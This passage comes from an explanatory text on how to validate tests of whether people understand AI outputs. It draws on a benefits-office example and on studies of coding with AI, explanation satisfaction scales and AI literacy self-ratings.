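Test builders also report a content validity index for the whole test, but they calculate it in different ways. Statistics By Jim, a website that teaches statistics, defines it as the average of the questions' content validity ratios. Nurse researchers start from the share of experts who rate each question relevant. According to *The content validity index* (2006), some then average those shares, while others report the proportion of questions that every expert rates relevant. If nine out of ten experts rate each of the 12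 questions relevant, averaging the shares gives 0.90, but requiring unanimous agreement gives zero. A report that gives the index without the method is therefore hard to interpret.

### What expert agreement cannot show

Experts rate only the questions they are given. Statistics By Jim points out that the ratio separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but doesn't identify missing parts of the subject. Ten experts could give all four questions about outdated facts a perfect score without anyone noticing that the test has no questions about omissions. The office can reduce this risk by asking the experts, before they see any questions, to list what reviewers need to know, and then comparing their lists with the blueprint.

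That doesn't help if the experts all overlook the same thing. Suppose all ten learned the job from the same trainer, who taught them to start with the payslips. They may agree that income is the most important thing to check because that is where they have always found errors. Including people with different experience, such as a tenants' adviser who handles appeals, makes this less likely.

Sometimes nobody knows how the system fails. If it occasionally merges two people with the same surname and reviewers have never caught the error, no expert will call a question about it essential. Adding more experts won't help if they don't know about the error either. To find such faults, the office needs staff to read a random sample of files from the beginning, without the AI's summary, and then compare their findings with the summary.

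Even this will miss rare faults. If staff check 200 files and find no merged surnames, the fault could still affect up to about 1.5% of files, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no affected files about 5% of the time. An office that handles 20,000 claims a year could have about 300 affected summaries a year.

### Interviews, a pilot and revision

Experts know what a question is supposed to mean, but test takers may read it differently. In a cognitive interview, a person answers a question while telling an interviewer what she thinks it means and how she reaches her answer.

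Suppose a trainee correctly changes the £1,900 income to £1,500, but explains in the interview that she always leaves out the wages of adult children. Her rule gave the right answer only because this son had moved out. The office could add a sound summary in which an adult son still lives at home and his wage counts, which someone using her rule would wrongly reject. Another trainee might miss the error because he thinks "household" means the people named on the tenancy agreement, so the wording may need to change. A few interviews can uncover problems like these, and the office should hold a few more after it rewrites the questions.

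The next step is to pilot the whole test under the conditions reviewers will face in the real one. The office might recruit 30 reviewers from other regions, so that its own staff don't see the questions early. For each question, it calculates how many people answered correctly and whether high scorers on the rest of the test did better on it than low scorers.

If seven of the ten lowest scorers get a question right but only four of the ten highest do, the key may be wrong, or the better reviewers may have spotted a complication the question writer overlooked. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, so it is a reason to recheck the question rather than proof that it is bad. A question that 29 of the 30 reviewers get right hardly distinguishes between them, but the office may still want to keep it if the one who gets it wrong could not safely handle a claim alone.

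The pilot also shows whether people run out of time and whether one question gives away the answer to another. After dropping any bad questions, the office has to check the remaining ones against the blueprint. If two of the three questions about omissions fail, deleting them may make scores more consistent, but it leaves only one question on a topic that was meant to make up a quarter of the test. The office needs to write replacements and try those out too.

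### A test of people's own code

The benefits office can give everyone the same files, but a software developer who works with a coding agent ends up with code that nobody else has, so a fixed test can't cover it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions about each person's code.

The researchers recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks, leaving 54. The students first took a background quiz on web programming, with questions from LinkedIn because no validated inventory exists for the subject. They then had up to 50 minutes to program a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the code directly, and the student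 could accept or reject its changes. The other was a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax, so the students had to write the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that a test would follow.

The test had 12 questions, divided equally between the three languages of the website: HTML for the page, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game. The students couldn't look at their code, apart from the pieces that appeared in the questions. There were four kinds:

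- Three recall questions asked which functions or other named parts were in the student's code.
- Three recall questions showed two pieces of code that do the same thing and asked which one was the student's.
- Three reasoning questions asked what a piece of code was for.
- Three reasoning questions asked how the website would behave if someone changed the code in a certain way.

For the recall questions, the researchers took the right answers from the student's code and had GPT-5.2, a language model, write the wrong ones (distractors). For the reasoning questions, they wrote templates, which the model filled in. One template is for a question about what would happen if only the label on the game's status message changed. The message would never update, because the JavaScript finds it by its old label.

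### Checking the questions

A language model can write a fluent question with a wrong answer key. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 30 questions from their pilot and later checked the ones the students had answered. For questions about named parts of the CSS and JavaScript, a program checked whether the right answers were in the student's code and the distractors weren't, and at least 99% passed in both groups. A person had to check the HTML questions, and about 95% of a sample of 60 passed. In another sample of 40 reasoning questions, every key was right, though for one question the model had picked a different function from the one the template called for.

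The researchers also checked whether the distractors gave the answer away. Two students answered 12 questions without seeing the code behind them and got 38% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. If each of them answered all 12, that is about nine right answers out of 24. Guessing would produce nine or fewer about 15% of the time, so there is no sign of a giveaway. But with only 24 answers, the students' true rate could be from about 19% to 59%, so a small giveaway is still possible.

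The researchers describe this check for the recall questions. The reasoning questions raise a different problem because they show the relevant code. One asks how the CSS selector "body" determines which parts of the page a rule applies to, which anyone who knows CSS can answer about someone else's website. To measure how much the score depends on knowing one's own code, the researchers could have given the reasoning questions to programmers of similar ability who had never seen that code.

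### What the scores showed

| Kind of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select named parts | 70.1% | 79.3% | 9 |
| Identify own code | 59.3% | 96.0% | 37 |
| Purpose of a piece of code | 63.0% | 86.0% | 23 |
| Effect of a change | 74.1% | 75.0% | 1 |

Agent users completed the game more accurately and quickly than chatbot users, but they understood their code less well on three of the four kinds of question. They still scored lower after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of each student's game. Agent users did particularly poorly at identifying their own code, scoring 59.3%, or 18.6% after correction for guessing. Chatbot users scored 96.0%, or 92.0% after the same correction.

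How much worse the agent users score depends on how the blueprint weights the four kinds of question. The gap is about 17 points if all four count equally, but it would be 23 with only the recall questions and 12 with only the reasoning questions. Predicting the effect of a change is probably the most useful of these abilities for a reviewer, while recognising one's own code matters less when it is on the screen. The groups barely differed at predicting changes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves.

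The students then had 20 minutes to extend their code by adding a new way to win, colouring the symbols and adding a reset button. Both groups could use only the chatbot for help. The agent users did about as well as the chatbot users, scoring an estimated 4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 20. The researchers' statistical model estimates that agent users gained about 18 points by starting with better code and lost about 20 by understanding it less.

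This fits the idea that understanding helps people extend code, but the researchers didn't assign students to understand more or less, so other differences between them could contribute. The extension score also depended on the first task, because a student whose game had no working turns automatically failed the rules about coloured symbols, however well she understood what to do. A tester who wants an extension task to measure understanding alone should give everyone working code to start from.

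The seven agent users who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. These groups are tiny and can overlap, and those who accepted changes file by file had also done better on the background quiz. Students who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher, unlike participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Part of that link may come from the difference between agent users and the other students, since agent users rated their understanding lower and also scored lower.

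All the participants were students working on a small game, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They were also checking code they had requested themselves, whereas many reviewers check work that someone else requested.

### Whether questions can be equivalent across people

If each person gets different questions, a low score may mean that they understood less or that their questions were harder. Balepur and colleagues used the same templates, model and settings for everyone's questions. They also compared questions from the two groups side by side, three of each kind, and saw no difference in difficulty or style.

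Researchers faced the same problem before language models could write questions. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed having a computer question students about code they had written. According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), the early generators filled in templates with facts extracted from the program. This makes a wrong answer key less likely than when a language model writes freely, but it doesn't make the questions equally hard. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) cites an earlier trial in which success on identical templates varied widely between programming tasks.

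In one study, 291 engineering students in Finland wrote a program to calculate average rainfall and then answered two or three generated questions about it. Although 90% of students solved the task, 27% got at least one question wrong. But 48 students never received the question about how the program handles errors because their code lacked the necessary structure, so their scores covered less than those of students who did.

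Something similar could have favoured the chatbot users in *(Im)Paired Programming*. If a student hadn't attempted part of the game, the researchers left out the questions about it. A chatbot user who gave up on the hardest part would then answer questions only about the parts she had managed to write. Agent users also had more code to remember, as their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. When a model writes an alternative to a student's own clumsy code, she may recognise hers by its style. If another model wrote the original code, she would find it harder to tell the two versions apart. The check with two students would reveal this problem only if it included enough hand-written code.

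These problems probably don't explain the whole result. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) avoided distractors by asking people to recall a line of the code they had just submitted. Of those who had worked without AI, 85% recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. This supports the finding about memory, but not the one about reasoning.

Model-written questions are therefore good enough for comparing groups, because some of the differences in difficulty average out. They are a weaker basis for judging one person, since a developer who fails by one question could fairly object that her colleague was tested on shorter code.

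A test can ask everyone about the same material, which makes scores easier to compare. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a new programming library with or without AI and found that AI use impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers, who took a quiz after coding two features with the library. However, an engineer could do well on a shared quiz without understanding the code she submitted.

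An employer could combine the two by asking every developer some questions about the same piece of unfamiliar code and some about code that developer had recently approved. To check the tailored questions, a colleague could study each developer's code without a time limit and then answer them. If she found one set much harder than the others, the employer would know not to compare developers' scores on those sets.

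### Leaving out what is hard to test

Test builders tend to choose the questions that are easiest to write and mark. Lehtinen and colleagues asked students to pick out the variable names in their program. This question is simple to generate for almost any code, but students who got it wrong did no worse on the course than those who got it right. The other two questions were about how the program runs and what a line is for, and students who failed either one typically earned fewer course points.

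Balepur and colleagues note that earlier researchers tested understanding of code by having people debug it, but their own test does not require students to find any mistakes. The test suits their aim of comparing two ways of working. However, an employer who used it to select code reviewers would not be testing whether candidates can find mistakes, which is the main part of the job.

At the benefits office, the hardest skills to test are those that reviewers use over time. A reviewer may need to notice over several months that summaries of self-employed people's claims keep going wrong, or to stay alert on a Friday afternoon after 40 sound summaries in a row. A 12-question test can't reproduce either situation. If the analyst removes these skills from the blueprint, the remaining rows will look like the whole job, and managers will treat a high score as proof of skills the test didn't cover.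 She should keep them in the blueprint with zero questions beside them, and the office can look for evidence of them elsewhere, for instance by planting errors in reviewers' normal work.

### Questions that go out of date

Suppose an update lets the summary system read handwriting, but the new version sometimes treats two people with the same surname as one person. The answer keys to the two prediction questions are now wrong, and reviewers who have kept up with the change will lose marks for correct answers. Any question about a missing handwritten note still has a correct key, since a summary without the note would be incomplete, but it now tests for a fault that reviewers will rarely see. The test also has no question about the new error with surnames.

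Rerunning the test files after each update will catch the wrong keys, but it will reveal the new fault only if one of those files happens to trigger it. To find the fault otherwise, the office has to repeat the check of randomly chosen files and then revise the ratings in the blueprint. It should also record which version of the system each question assumes, so that it knows which questions to look at first. Questions about the instructions can stay until the instructions change, so the office can use them to compare this year's reviewers with last year's.

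Writing fresh questions for each output, as Balepur and colleagues did, keeps the questions relevant to what people are reviewing. But the templates still reflect someone's earlier view of what matters, and the model that fills them in can change. If the office switches to a newer model that writes more convincing wrong answers, scores may fall even though its reviewers understand their work as well as before.

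## Does the score reflect understanding or something else?

A newer question-writing model is one of many things that can change scores without changing what reviewers understand. A reviewer may score well because she reads quickly, already knows the rules on housing support, has a good memory, tries harder than her colleagues or picks up hints from the questions. If the office instead asks her how well she understands her work, her answer may show only how confident she is.

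Construct validation consists largely of testing these rival explanations. The tester lists what else could produce the scores, finds a situation where understanding and a rival would produce different results, and checks which result occurs. Someone can always think of another rival, but each time a plausible rival fails, the office has more reason to believe its interpretation.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two faults that make a score less meaningful. Construct underrepresentation means the measure covers only part of the ability being tested, as the handbook questions did. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than that ability affects the scores. For example, AI can raise people's scores by making their answers longer or more fluent, so a reviewer who drafted her answers with a chatbot might gain marks without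 understanding more.

### Checks for each rival

To check for reading skill, the office could give staff a reading test on an unrelated subject, such as beekeeping. If comprehension scores correlate more closely with the reading scores than with other signs of understanding, the comprehension test may mostly measure reading. The office could also write a version of the questions in simpler language and give it to randomly chosen staff. If the simpler version helps slow readers much more than fast ones, part of the original test's difficulty came from its wording. The score should reflect some reading skill, since the job involves forty-page files, but the questions shouldn't demand more of it than the job does.

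Prior domain knowledge is harder to separate from understanding, because reviewers need it too. Someone with twenty years in housing may guess that an adult son's wage is the problem before opening the file. The office can find out how well people score on prior knowledge alone by asking them the questions without the file. It can also test experienced housing officers who have never used the AI system. They should do well on questions about the rules and badly on the two about what the system will miss. If they do just as well on those two, those questions don't measure knowledge of the system.

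To check whether scores depend on memory, the tester can let a random half of the reviewers keep the material in front of them. If a gap between two groups of reviewers disappears among those who can look things up, the groups differed in what they remembered. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students who used AI averaged 0.89 on the coding assessment, against 0.69 for those who didn't, but scored lower on a quiz about what they retained. When the researchers repeated the quiz later, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. On one task, the students without AI had worked for 11.4 minutes on average, against 5.9 minutes for the AI users, so they may have remembered more because they spent longer looking at the code.

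Effort affects scores most when the test has no consequences for the reviewers. A reviewer who answers a question about a forty-page file in 20 seconds has not read the file, so response times reveal some careless answers. Offering a random half of the reviewers a bonus for correct answers would show how much scores depend on motivation.

The office could check whether a confident manner raises marks in an oral examination by having a second marker read only the transcripts. If the second marker's marks are very different from the examiner's, manner probably influenced the examiner.

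Cues to an answer can come from the question's own wording or from other questions. Shen and Tamkin found cues from other questions when they piloted their programming quiz with 20 people. Screen recordings showed participants scrolling back and forth, because code in one question helped them guess the answer to another. They split the quiz into several pages, and recordings of the next pilot showed less of this. Asking people each question separately, without the material, would not have revealed the problem.

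Their first two pilots showed that help from an AI system could also explain the scores. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with 107 people and stricter warnings, about 25% still did, for the quiz as well as the coding. The researchers then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording and used the recordings to confirm that people had followed the rules. An unsupervised online test for reviewers would have the same weakness.

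### Correlations with other measures

The office can check several rivals at once by giving the same people several measures. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between measures of the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation between measures of different things. Suppose 120 reviewers from several regions take the old handbook test, the new 12-question test and four other measures, with these invented results:

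| Other measure | Correlation with handbook test | Correlation with new test |
|---|---|---|
| Oral examination on a recent case | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reading test on an unrelated subject | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Memory test on invented facts | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Self-rated understanding | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The new test correlates most strongly with the oral examination. The handbook test correlates twice as strongly with the memory test as with the oral examination, so it looks more like a test of memory.

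Good readers may do better on both the new test and the oral examination, which would make the two correlate even if neither measured understanding. The office can estimate how much of the correlation remains among people with equal reading scores. If T is the written test, O the oral examination and R the reading test, this partial correlation is:

$r_{TO \cdot R} = \frac{r_{TO} - r_{TR}\,r_{OR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TR}^2)(1 - r_{OR}^2)}}$

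Suppose the oral examination and the reading test correlate at 0.40. The new test's adjusted correlation with the oral examination is then (0.60 − 0.35 × 0.40) ÷ √(0.8775 × 0.84), or about 0.54, so reading explains little of that link. For the handbook test, the adjusted correlation is about 0.10, so most of the link disappears. An unreliable reading test would leave some of the effect of reading in these adjusted figures.

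No single cutoff separates a good result from a bad one, and with 120 people, a measured correlation of 0.35 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.50. Before it sees the data, the office should therefore write down which correlations it expects to be larger, because afterwards it could find an explanation for almost any set of results.

Measures can also correlate because they share a format. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure people's competence with AI, reports results for a 51-question test of AI literacy (general knowledge and skill in using and judging AI). Among 514 German-speaking adults, scores correlated 0.58 with another knowledge test but only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy.

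Self-ratings can agree closely with each other but only weakly with a knowledge test. *Meta AI literacy scale* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024) studied a questionnaire on which people rate their AI skills from 0 to 10 on 34 statements. Among 149 English speakers, its AI literacy score correlated as highly as 0.93 with part of another self-rating questionnaire. Among 120 German speakers, it correlated 0.21 with a knowledge test. The questionnaire comparison alone would have looked like excellent convergent evidence.

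Koch and colleagues also predicted that ratings would not correlate highly with intelligence, data literacy or general computing skills, but they had no data to test this. Strong correlations with similar measures can't substitute for that test, because general ability or confidence could produce them.

### Which questions go together

Factor analysis identifies groups of questions that people tend to get right or wrong together, or rate similarly. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the tester states the expected groups in advance and checks how well they reproduce the correlations between answers. The benefits office might expect its questions about outdated facts and omissions to form one group, since both require comparing a summary with a file. If the questions grouped by file length instead, reading speed or fatigue would be a likely explanation. The two prediction questions are too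 few to show much about whether prediction is a separate ability.

Testers can use the results to correct their idea of what a test measures. Koch and colleagues studied a questionnaire based on a theory that treated the ability to create AI as part of AI literacy. People's answers suggested that it was a distinct but related ability, so the questionnaire now scores it separately.

However, the grouping doesn't reveal what the questions have in common. The questionnaire's structure fitted the answers of 300 German speakers and 219 English speakers reasonably well, but the questions might group together because confident people rate themselves highly on all of them. More than one structure can also fit the same answers. Verí reports that a short, 12-question version of the AI literacy test fitted models with one ability and with six. The six two-question parts were too unreliable to interpret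 separately, so only the total score was usable.

### Comparing groups

A known-groups comparison tests whether people who should understand more score higher. But experienced staff also know more about housing, and the weakest recruits from their year may have left, so they may outscore new recruits without understanding the AI's outputs any better. The office learns more if it first predicts which questions the groups will differ on. For instance, experienced reviewers from an office that still writes its summaries by hand should beat recruits at spotting outdated facts, but not at predicting what the AI system will miss.

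Koch and colleagues found that people who said they used AI more often rated their AI literacy higher, with a correlation of 0.49 among 120 participants. They count this as evidence that the questionnaire can distinguish heavier users from lighter ones. But participants reported both their AI use and their literacy themselves, so anyone who likes to seem good with technology would overstate both. Work records would be a better way to identify experienced reviewers.

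The office should also check whether people with different first languages do equally well on each question when they have the same score on the rest of the test. Matching people by score matters because the groups may differ in experience, which would also affect their pass rates. Suppose a question uses the phrase "in arrears". Among reviewers who answered eight of the other 11 questions correctly, 80% of native English speakers get it right, compared with 50% of the others. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and it suggests that the question is harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the rest of the test.

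The office could replace the phrase with "behind with the rent" and see whether the gap closes. But if real tenancy letters use "in arrears", reviewers need to know the term, and the question may be fair as it stands. A gap can also appear by chance when groups are small. With 30 people in the second group, the 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

This method can't detect a problem that affects every question equally. If the whole test uses difficult English, a non-native speaker who scores eight may understand more than a native speaker with the same score, and matching them by score will hide this difference. Oral exams in each person's strongest language could reveal it.

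Translated tests raise the same issue. A questionnaire can have the same structure in German and English even if a rating of 7 means something different in each. According to Verí, a 2024 review by Lintner of 16 AI literacy scales found that nobody had examined their validity across cultures.

### Hoffman's explanation scales

Asking reviewers to rate their own understanding is quicker than any of this, but a reviewer who has misread a file would have to notice what she missed to give herself a low rating.

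*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out two scales for judging explanations of AI systems. The goodness checklist is for researchers who did not build the system, and they use it to judge qualities such as whether an explanation is clear and precise. The satisfaction scale is for users. After working with the system, they rate the explanation on points such as whether it has enough detail, seems complete and helps them judge when to trust the system. The same team published a journal version of its measures, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).

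Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand. They measure actual understanding separately, and hypothesize that satisfying explanations help users build an accurate picture of the system. A study that uses the satisfaction scale to measure understanding therefore assumes this hypothesis is true.

To validate the scale, the researchers asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Average content validity ratios for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. But the researchers counted both "useful" and "essential" votes, whereas Lawshe's ratio counts only "essential" ones. A statement that everyone rated "useful" would therefore score +1 instead of −1. Many people found a statement about irrelevant details confusing,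 so the researchers recalculated the results without it.

They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic measures how consistently people respond across the statements on a scale, and values near 1 mean high consistency.

Finally, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were thin and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but the reported probability of getting one this big by chance was just under 8%, above the usual 5% limit. The printed F statistic of 0.455 doesn't match that probability, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

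Hoffman and colleagues' evidence supports only the claim that the statements in the satisfaction scale seem relevant to satisfaction and that people may prefer good explanations to deliberately poor ones. They conclude that the scale is valid, but they didn't check whether satisfied users understood more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes the scale as widely used but not psychometrically validated.

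*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) shows how people's satisfaction with an explanation can differ from their understanding. In the experiment, 127 volunteers saw a simulated app judge whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some volunteers saw causal explanations (e.g. John was over the limit because he drank five units), others saw counterfactual ones (e.g. John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three), and a control group saw only the result. The volunteers then predicted the app's decisions about new people, without explanations or feedback.

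People made more accurate predictions with counterfactual explanations than with the control descriptions, but no more accurate ones than with causal explanations. They still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. A company that chose between the two based on user satisfaction would pick the counterfactual explanations, with no evidence that they helped users understand the app better.

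### How closely self-ratings follow test scores

The largest samples that compare self-ratings with test scores come from research on AI literacy. Verí combined three correlations:

| Study | People | Correlation between self-rating and test |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues (2024) | 120 | 0.21 |
| 51-question test (2025) | 514 | 0.04 |
| 12-question version (2026) | 2,131 reported | 0.05 |

The calculation converts each correlation $r$ to $z = \operatorname{atanh}(r)$, which hardly changes small values, and gives it a weight of $N - 3$, where $N$ is the number of people. Verí's model can also allow for real differences between studies, but it estimated these at about zero, so a simple weighted average gives the same answer:

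(117 × 0.213 + 511 × 0.040 + 2,128 × 0.050) ÷ 2,756 ≈ 0.055

The 95% interval for the correlation between people's self-ratings and their scores runs from −0.047 to 0.156. Even at the top of that interval, self-ratings would account for only about 2.4% of the variation in scores (0.156 squared), so they would be almost no help in predicting them.

Unreliable measurement can't explain these results, although it does pull correlations towards zero. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The 51-question test had a reliability of 0.83. Even if the self-ratings had a reliability of only 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.04 ÷ √(0.83 × 0.80), or about 0.05.

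The pooled estimate has serious limits. All three studies come from one research program and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The 12-question study supplies 77% of the weight, and its reported figures are inconsistent. It gives a p-value of 0.11, the probability of seeing a correlation at least this large by chance if there were none, but a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should give about 0.02. A sample of roughly 1,000 would match the reported p-value, and the weighted average would still be about 0.06, but the article doesn't report a smaller sample. Without that study, the estimate rises to 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.747 to 0.828, which excludes only very strong correlations.

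A separate study by Zhang and colleagues, which Verí kept out of the main estimate, compared 288 teachers' scores on four parts of a self-rating questionnaire with their scores on three parts of a test. The 12 correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, which makes it less likely that the weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores is peculiar to one research program.

AI literacy is also much broader than understanding an output. Someone rating her ability to use AI must consider many tools and situations, and may not have the test's topics in mind. As Koch and colleagues expected, self-rated knowledge of AI correlated with test scores, at 0.25. But people's ratings of how well they control their emotions while using AI correlated more strongly, at 0.41. The researchers suggest that emotional control helps people learn, though with a dozen correlations in a sample of 120, the higher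 figure may be partly due to chance. A reviewer judging whether she has understood one summary is answering a narrower question, and these studies don't show how accurate her answer would be.

### When self-rating is the right measure

Self-rating suits claims about how people feel. If the benefits office wants to know whether training made staff more confident, whether they find the system's explanations satisfying, or where they think they need help, it should ask them, because a test of understanding would not measure these things.

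The office can also use ratings and test scores together. A reviewer who scores 5 out of 12 and believes she understands everything may not ask for help, while one who scores 11 and doubts herself may waste time rechecking sound summaries. They need different support, and the office could not identify either of them from one measure alone.

Asking people what they do may be more informative than asking them how good they are. Verí describes a 13-statement questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about habits such as verifying AI output. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. This result supports using the questionnaire for similar tasks, but it doesn't make ratings of understanding any more accurate.

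### Making understanding harder on purpose

Two scores may correlate because something unmeasured affects both. To reduce this problem, a tester can run an experiment that makes the material harder to understand for a randomly chosen group, which should then score lower if the test measures understanding. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in reading skill, domain knowledge and memory, so those differences are unlikely to explain a large gap.

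For example, the benefits office could give every new recruit a guide to the system, but leave out the warning about handwriting for a random half. The incomplete guide should lower scores on the prediction questions but not on the question about when to send a summary back. If it lowers scores on both, the recruits may have found it confusing or stopped trying.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment of this kind with 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers registered their main predictions and analysis before collecting data. Each participant saw wavy lines that a simulated AI system had sorted into two classes. The researchers had added either a peak somewhere in the line, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so the added peak or valley was hard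 to find by eye. A coloured band showed which part of the line the decision supposedly depended on, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four levels of correctness. In the best condition, the band fully covered the right region, apart from some visual noise. In the others, the researchers shifted the band so that it overlapped the right region by 85%, 70% or 55%, without changing its general appearance. Participants predicted the class of 20 lines and saw the right answer after each one. They were then scored on 20 more predictions without feedback, where guessing would get half right.

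| Overlap with the right region | People | Average correct | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Scores were 14.6 points lower at 70% than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because scores were already near chance and had little room to fall.

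This is good evidence that forward simulation scores respond to how much people can learn about a system. Nobody could have known these lines beforehand, and reading skill hardly mattered. Differences in effort are another possible explanation, since people who couldn't find a pattern may have given up. The researchers say they could not fully verify how hard people tried.

Scores also varied widely between participants. With fully correct explanations, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near 50%. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than three-quarters of the predictions right. So worse explanations mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

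The researchers also asked participants which pattern the AI used. Of those given fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Luck can't explain so many high scores, because someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of doing that well. But only 12 of the 23 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found none. The other 11 may have learned to use the band without working out the system's rule, or they may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers who predict well can also explain an output.

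Participants rated their understanding on statements adapted from Hoffman's satisfaction scale. When explanations were 100% correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, where average prediction scores were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Across all conditions, the five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with each other but no more than 0.24 with prediction scores. The correlations with prediction scores were 0.28 to 0.43 when explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero in the other conditions.

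This analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, but it may help explain why earlier studies disagree about self-ratings. Self-ratings may reflect understanding when people have accurate information and can tell whether they are making sense of it. If so, the ratings will be least useful when an explanation is misleading, which is when an employer most needs to know that reviewers have misunderstood.

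### Quiz scores after coding with AI

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without AI to test whether AI help reduces learning. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for explanations or complete code. All of them had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks using Trio, a library new to them that helps Python programs do several things at once. They then took a quiz without AI, which had 14 questions worth 27 points. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but its reported difference of 4.15 points is about 15% of 27.

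The researchers tried to rule out several other explanations for the quiz scores. They left out questions that required writing code, so that small syntax mistakes wouldn't lower scores. In their last pilot, people without AI had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints about it to the main study's tasks. They also adjusted for existing programming skill, measured by how long each person took on a warm-up task, and the gap between the groups' quiz scores barely changed. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

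The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. This fits what happened during the tasks, where people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. But the researchers broke the scores down by question type only in an exploratory analysis, so this is weaker evidence than a registered prediction would have been.

Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who only had it write code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But people chose these approaches themselves, so the second group may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

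The group without AI also rated its own learning higher. Average self-ratings can therefore rank groups correctly even when individual ratings are a poor measure of how much each person learned.

The lower scores don't by themselves validate the quiz. They can't establish both that AI reduced understanding and that the quiz measures understanding, because drawing either conclusion from them requires assuming the other.

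Other trials of AI help have had conflicting results, so its effect is not settled enough to serve as the assumption. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. A study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues found no detectable difference in knowledge gained, while trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people found that AI help lowered later unaided performance. To validate a quiz, a tester should vary something whose effect on understanding is less disputed, such as whether people see the page that explains how the system works.

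## Do test scores predict how well people review?

A test can measure understanding well and still be useless for choosing reviewers if high scorers don't catch more errors than low scorers. To find out whether they do, the benefits office has to compare test scores with a measure of how well each person reviews, called the criterion. If the criterion is poor, a test that does predict how well people review can appear not to.

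### Why overall accuracy misleads

The share of summaries a reviewer judges correctly can be a misleading criterion, because a reviewer who catches no errors can score as well as one who catches most of them. Suppose two reviewers check the same 48 summaries, of which 36 are sound and 12 contain an error. The first approves everything, so she is right about the 36 sound summaries and scores 75%. The second approves 27 of the sound summaries and catches nine of the errors, which also makes 36 correct decisions. If the second reviewer had done far better on the comprehension test, the office would wrongly conclude from their equal scores that the test didn't predict how well people review.

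*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people could have scored 75% by accepting every answer an AI system gave. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned the language model GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% accuracy of the model's own first guesses.

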